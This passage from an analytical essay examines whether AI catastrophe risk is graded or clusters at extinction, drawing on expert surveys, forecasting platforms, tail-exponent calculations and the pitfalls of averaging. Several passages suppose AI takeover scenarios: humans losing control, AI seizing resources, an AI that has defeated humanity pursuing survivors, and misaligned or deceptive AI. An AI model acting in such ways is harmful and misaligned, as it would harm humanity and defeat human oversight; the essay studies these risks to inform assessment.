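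*Beyond Existential Risk* also discusses reasons someone might accept Dichotomy. One is that any society that survives will eventually discover the best way to live and adopt it. Another is that value has an upper limit, in which case most surviving societies might come close to it. The first reason requires people to agree on what is best and to remain free to change course, and a lock-in could prevent both. The second depends on how value grows with the size of a civilisation, and philosophers disagree about that.

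In a comment on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, one reader defends a weaker version of Dichotomy. On this view, many different outcomes could be locked in, but most of those that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10% of the value that was otherwise possible. This is plausible for someone who thinks a good future requires getting several things right. For example, if a future's value is the product of five factors, such as freedom, equality and concern for animals, a world that does 60% as well as possible on each has about 8% of the possible value. The same world has 60% if the value is the sum of the factors. Whether the distribution has two peaks can therefore depend on a theory of value, even among people who agree about what will happen.

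### Deaths this century and the value of the long future

A disaster can be severe when measured by deaths but minor when measured by the share of humanity's future that is lost. Suppose a collapse kills 4 billion people, about half of humanity, and the survivors take 1,000 years to rebuild. If humanity would otherwise have lasted a million years, it loses only 0.1% of its future, even if the years before recovery have no value.

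| Outcome | Deaths this century | Share lost of a million-year future | Share lost of a 10,000-year future | Share lost if value is discounted by 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster with 10 years to recovery | 800 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 18% |
| Collapse with 1,000 years to recovery | 4 billion | 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Extinction | 8 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The harm is graded if it is measured in deaths, but it clusters at two extremes if it is measured as the share of a million-year future that is lost. Even the worst recoverable disaster would remove close to 0% of that future, while extinction would remove 100%. Neither measure is more scientific than the other. Someone who mainly wants to protect people alive today has good reason to count deaths, while someone who gives equal weight to every future generation will care far more about whether the harm is permanent.

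The two-peaked result depends on humanity having a very long future if it survives, which requires the risk of permanent loss to fall. With Ord's constant risk of 1% a century, that future would last only about 10,000 years on average, and the thousand-year collapse would take up a tenth of it. A persistent risk therefore makes permanent loss certain in the end, but it also makes partial disasters a larger share of what people stand to lose.

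Discounting, which gives less weight to benefits the further in the future they are, makes harm graded again in a different way. At 2% a year, a disaster that wiped out all value for ten years would destroy 18% of the future's discounted value, and one that lasted 35 years would destroy half. If the disaster lasted more than a few centuries, it would hardly matter whether civilisation ever recovered. Many philosophers reject discounting people's wellbeing in this way, because it treats a death in 300 years as hundreds of times less important than a death today.

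The time horizon has a similar effect on probabilities. In the original three-state model, damage is seven times as likely as loss after ten years. Loss overtakes damage after about 65 years, and after 1,000 years it is 64 times as likely. Two people who agree on all four yearly chances could therefore give opposite descriptions of the risk if one looks a year ahead and the other looks a million years ahead.

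Averages can hide the same difference. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of what is possible. The 10% for Flourishing could mean that every surviving society achieves a tenth of what is possible, or that one in ten achieves everything and the others almost nothing.

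If humans lost control, the effect on the value of the long future would depend on what those in control did with it, and on how much it matters that people choose their own future. Vredenburgh argues that a world should also count as an existential outcome if people survive with extremely low wellbeing, for instance because AI systems take most of the resources. By that standard, two worlds in which people had lost the same amount of power could be at opposite ends of the scale of harm, depending on how well they lived.

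## What expert forecasts say about intermediate outcomes

No AI disaster has yet caused harm near the middle of the range, so researchers have asked experts and experienced forecasters how likely harms of different sizes are. Respondents assign a lot of probability to harms between an ordinary accident and the death of a tenth of humanity. But many forecasters also expect that an AI disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone. They do not expect the same of a nuclear war or an epidemic that killed as many people.

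### Twenty-four risks and five levels of harm

Saeri and colleagues ranked 24 AI risks using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Some experts had nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

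The experts estimated how likely each risk was to reach each of five levels of severity, first assuming that companies and governments would add no new safeguards, then assuming "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks. The top level, catastrophic harm, begins at about a million deaths or $100 billion. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level by 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or an AI's own goals. With pragmatic efforts, that estimate fell to 12%, but every risk still had at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm.

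Adding these percentages does not give the overall chance of catastrophe. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same few events accounted for all the risks, the overall chance could be as low as 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues expect the risks to be correlated and did not ask for a combined figure.

The middle of the range can be worked out roughly from the published averages. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, a risk's mean severity is the number of each level, from 1 to 5, multiplied by that level's share of the points and added up. Let m be the mean, c the share on level 5, and q the combined share on levels 3 and 4 ("substantial" and "severe"). The smallest possible q occurs when all the points below the middle are on level 2 and all those in the middle are on level 4. Then

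m = 2(1 − c − q) + 4q + 5c

and therefore q is at least (m − 2 − 3c)/2. At most, q includes everything that isn't catastrophic.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity | Catastrophic | Substantial or severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 42% to 79% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 43% to 79% |
| Centralisation of power | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 46% to 82% |

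In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a presentation of the results, Thompson reports that the experts saw a 30% to 50% chance of severe or worse harm for each of three top risks, including the first two in the table. If levels 4 and 5 together have at most 50% of the points, the middle share for those two risks must be at least 56%. The panel's average forecast therefore has no gap between small harm and catastrophe.

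However, some of that middle is not very severe, since level 3 covers 1 to 99 casualties, which a bus crash can cause. Harm far above ordinary accidents but short of extinction belongs to level 4 and the lower part of level 5, and the study doesn't separate that part of level 5 from extinction.

The points may also describe many small harms instead of one large one. According to MIT FutureTech, experts were asked how likely each level of harm was "to occur from" a risk over five years. The question did not specify whether to add separate losses together. One expert estimated the combined yearly cost of biased AI decisions in hiring, insurance and lending at more than $2 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the pilot's $10 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that every year.

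### LEAP's forecasts for 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026.

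One question was whether AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that the event, if it happened, would come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. The experts' overall chance of such an event by 2031 is therefore about 16% (0.62 × 0.25).

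The Delphi experts were much more pessimistic, giving a higher chance (21.5%) to much greater harm from a single risk, and by an earlier date. The difference may arise partly because the rubric also counts harms such as a total surveillance state, and partly because the study asked only specialists in each risk. The study is a better guide to which risks experts fear most than to how likely a catastrophe is.

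LEAP also asked about a *global catastrophe*, an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Forecasters considered two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work.

| Global catastrophe from AI by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
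| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The experts thus consider it likely that AI will cause at least one serious disaster by 2050, but unlikely that it will kill a tenth of humanity. Nearly all of the 62% probability is for smaller disasters. The survey included no death toll between 50 and about 800 million, so it can't show whether the experts expect a disaster with a hundred deaths or one with ten million.

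Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that faster progress leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether harm would reach a tenth of humanity, and some expected early disasters to bring protective laws in time. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count as restricting a release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that a government can restrict a powerful model before a major disaster.

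In the rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast was a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert. The median share was 67% in this scenario and roughly 30% in the slow-progress scenario.

### Cybercrime and democratic backsliding

Two other LEAP questions concern harms that can grow gradually. One was how much money Americans would report losing to cybercrime. They reported losing nearly $21 billion in 2025.

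| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The forecasts for 2031 imply that losses will grow by about 14% a year if AI progress is slow and 22% if it is rapid. Losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach $86 billion in 2031. The median expert therefore expects growth to slow even if AI advances rapidly. This is surprising, because many respondents thought AI would help criminals more than their targets.

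The experts also gave a one-in-four chance that losses in the rapid scenario would reach $93 billion or more, only a third above the median. They seem to expect fraud to keep growing without a sudden jump. Even in the slow scenario, the forecast losses total well over $100 billion between 2026 and 2030. That total would count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale, though no single fraud would come close to qualifying.

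On democracy, the experts forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies will be authoritarian in 2040. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, classifies two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expected about two in 2040 as well. Assuming rapid AI progress, however, the experts gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four and a 5% chance of at least five. If the ten countries stay the same, at least two of the other eight would have to become authoritarian for the total to reach four, and at least three for it to reach five.

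These figures are close to what we would see if countries became authoritarian independently. If each of the eight countries had a 12% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance of at least two would be 25% and the chance of at least three 6%. If a single cause could make them all authoritarian, such as a method of AI surveillance that worked everywhere, at least three would be almost as likely as at least two. The experts apparently expect countries to become authoritarian separately, which would leave the world partly democratic. Two rounded numbers are weak evidence for this, and the question covered only the situation in 2040, not whether anyone could restore democracy later.

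### How often would a catastrophe become near-extinction?

LEAP's ninth survey had no question about extinction, but older forecasts compare it with lesser catastrophes. On the website Metaculus, volunteers forecast events and earn points for accuracy. One series of questions covered disasters before 2100 that kill at least 10% of humanity within five years, and near-extinction, in which the population also falls by at least 95% within 25 years. The September 2023 figures give more weight to users with better records.

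| Cause | At least 10% die | Near-extinction | Near-extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.16% | 3.39% | 55% |
| Nuclear war | 2.86% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Engineered pathogens | 1.52% | 0.07% | 5% |

In June 2022, forecasters had put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 3.06% and of near-extinction from AI at 1.56%. Over the next 15 months they doubled their estimate for catastrophe, but the share of it that ended in near-extinction rose only from 51% to 55%. They had apparently become more worried about AI without changing their minds much about how severe an AI catastrophe would be.

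Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurred, would reduce the population by 95% or more. The median of the 226 answers was 68%. The mean was lower, at 60%, because some people gave much lower answers. For catastrophes from causes outside the main categories, the corresponding figure was 22%.

AI might differ from the other dangers because it could keep going. A nuclear war ends when the missiles run out, and an epidemic slows as people avoid one another, but an AI that had defeated humanity could pursue the survivors for decades. That reasoning applies to an AI that seizes control, but not to one that helps terrorists make a pathogen, which would be no more likely to kill everyone than the same pathogen made without AI.

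Metaculus forecasts about extinction also have a scoring problem. Nobody can collect points after a disaster that kills everyone, so a user who cared only about points would always predict survival. The effect is probably small because few of today's users expect to be collecting points in 2100, but that also leaves them little incentive to be accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to provide a better incentive in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. For distant events, the organisers rewarded participants who correctly predicted what the others would forecast. These predictions can be scored before 2100, but being good at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with being good at predicting events. Superforecasters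 did better than the experts at this task mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters.

| Forecasts from 2022 for AI by 2100 | At least 10% die | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |

The shares are lower than on Metaculus partly because extinction was defined more strictly, as at most 5,000 survivors, whereas a 95% fall from today's population would leave about 400 million. Several teams argued that killing the last few people would be extremely difficult. Two million people live in the Sahara, and some isolated tribes need nothing from the outside world. One team compared them to raccoons, which people have no reason to hunt to extinction. These are good reasons to doubt extinction, but they give less reason to expect humanity to recover, since scattered survivors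 might never regain control from an AI.

The superforecasters also expected extinction to be a much smaller part of the danger in the near future. For 2030, they gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe and a 0.0001% chance of extinction, which is 1% of the catastrophe risk. They therefore expected near-term disasters to stop short of extinction, but saw a considerable chance that a later disaster would cause it, when AI would be more capable.

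All these forecasts are old. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many superforecasters doubted that AI would have a large effect this century. When the organisers later asked them to assume that AI able to replace human workers would exist by 2070, their median forecast of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic questions that resolved within a few years. Nobody has a track record on questions about 2100, so it is unclear whether superforecasters or experts deserve more trust.

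### The slope between two thresholds

Any two exceedance probabilities give a rough tail exponent. If P₁ is the chance of harm of at least x₁, and P₂ the chance of harm of at least x₂, then

a = ln(P₁/P₂)/ln(x₂/x₁)

In LEAP's rapid scenario, P₁ is 62% at 50 deaths and P₂ is 5% at about 800 million deaths, so a is ln(12.4)/ln(16 million), or about 0.15. The table shows a for each pair of forecasts.

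| Forecast | Range of deaths | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| AI, LEAP, rapid progress | 50 people to 10% of humanity | 0.15 |
| AI, LEAP, slow progress | 50 people to 10% of humanity | 0.25 |
| AI, Metaculus, conditional question | 10% to 95% of humanity | 0.17 |
| AI, Metaculus, 2023 | 10% to 95% of humanity | 0.27 |
| AI, tournament experts, 2022 | 10% of humanity to almost everyone | 0.60 |
| AI, tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 10% of humanity to almost everyone | 0.75 |
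| Engineered pathogens, Metaculus, 2023 | 10% to 95% of humanity | 1.4 |
| Nuclear war, Metaculus, 2023 | 10% to 95% of humanity | 1.7 |

The LEAP and Metaculus exponents for AI are far below those for past wars and epidemics, which are about 0.5 to 0.7. With an exponent of 0.2, a disaster ten times as large is only 37% less likely.

The LEAP exponents are based on questions that don't quite match. The 62% forecast covers disasters that cost $100 billion without killing anyone, and it does not assume either slow or rapid progress. It also concerns a single event, while a global catastrophe can build up over five years. These mismatches have a limited effect on the exponents because the two thresholds are so far apart. If the chance of an event with 50 deaths were only 31%, the exponents would be 0.11 and 0.21.

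A more serious problem is that two points don't determine the shape of a curve. If the chance falls steadily as the death toll rises between LEAP's thresholds, the chance of an AI disaster with at least a million deaths by 2050 is between 5% and 14%, and most such disasters would kill less than a tenth of humanity. But in the rapid scenario, the chance could also drop to 6% at a thousand deaths and then stay almost level, so that nearly every disaster above that toll would become a global catastrophe. Both curves fit the two forecasts, although the first implies graded harm and the second implies a distribution with two peaks. A question about a million deaths would help to tell them apart.

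### Why a flat tail creates a second peak

A power law with a very flat tail produces a second peak at extinction, even without a special process that kills everyone. A power law has no upper limit, but a disaster can't kill more people than there are. If the power law describes how many people a disaster would kill in an unlimited population, then every disaster that would have killed more than 8 billion people instead kills exactly 8 billion.

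The next table shows how disasters with at least a million deaths would be distributed by final death toll. Two of the exponents come from 2023 Metaculus forecasts for AI and nuclear war. The one between them, 0.7, is roughly the value for past epidemics.

| Deaths | a = 0.27 | a = 0.7 | a = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million to 10 million | 46% | 80% | 98% |
| 10 million to 100 million | 25% | 16% | 2% |
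| 100 million to 1 billion | 13% | 3% | 0.04% |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 7% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| Everyone | 9% | 0.2% | almost 0 |

With an exponent of 0.27, the chance falls from row to row until the last one, extinction, where it rises because that row includes every outcome that would have been larger. This gives the distribution a second peak, but more than four in five of these disasters kill between 1 million and 1 billion people. Whether the result looks graded or all-or-nothing depends on the minimum death toll considered. Among disasters that kill at least a tenth of humanity, 54% would kill everyone, since 10^(−0.27) ≈ 0.54.

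This calculation assumes that killing the last billion people is no harder than killing the first. If the survivors are more isolated or better prepared, the curve bends down before it reaches the limit, as in the curves that Cirillo and Taleb fitted to wars and epidemics, and the peak shrinks or disappears. The arguments about the Sahara and isolated tribes are reasons to expect such a bend. But Metaculus forecasters put 3.39% on near-extinction and only 2.77% on all death tolls between 10% and 95% of humanity, so the peak is already present in their forecasts.

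### What averages hide

A mean severity can look moderate even if every expert expects an extreme. If half of a panel were certain of level 2 and the other half of level 5, the mean would be 3.5, close to the Delphi panel's 3.49 for dangerous capabilities. The Delphi panel can't have been split this way, because it put only 21.5% of its points on level 5.

Averages and medians of exceedance probabilities can also mislead, in different ways. Suppose three forecasters each assign a 6% chance to an AI disaster that kills at least a million people. One thinks it would kill 2 million people, another 1 billion, and another everyone.

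| Deaths of at least | Forecasts | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6%, 6%, 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 800 million | 0, 6%, 6% | 4% | 6% |
| 95% of humanity | 0, 0, 6% | 2% | 0 |

The means fall gradually, as they would if the risk were graded, although each forecaster expects a disaster of only one size. The medians show no risk of extinction, even though one forecaster in three thinks any such disaster would cause it. LEAP and the tournament both published medians. The median answers to separate questions may come from different people, so a curve drawn through them may not match anyone's opinion.

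For the Delphi study, it is possible to estimate how much of the spread is disagreement. The 95% confidence interval for the catastrophic share of dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the more the experts differ, the wider such an interval is. If all 120 experts on this risk answered, their individual figures have a standard deviation of about

√120 × (26.4 − 16.9)/3.92 ≈ 27 percentage points

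If every expert had been certain that a catastrophe would happen or certain that it would not, the standard deviation of their answers would have been 41 points instead of 27. Based on the ratio of the squares of these figures, disagreement between experts accounts for about 42% of the panel's uncertainty about whether the harm would be catastrophic. The rest comes from individual experts' doubt about their own answers. Disagreement accounts for 51% of the uncertainty for weapons and cyberattacks and 57% for centralisation of power. Roughly half of the uncertainty is therefore individual doubt, but some of the experts who are unsure may consider both minor harm and catastrophe plausible and see little chance of anything in between.

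The experts disagreed in their written comments about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones. Some thought it unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought that current systems could not have goals of their own at all. Another expected billions of dollars in losses from many agents whose goals were slightly wrong. Averaging these answers puts points on low, middle and high levels of harm, although only the last expert described an intermediate outcome.
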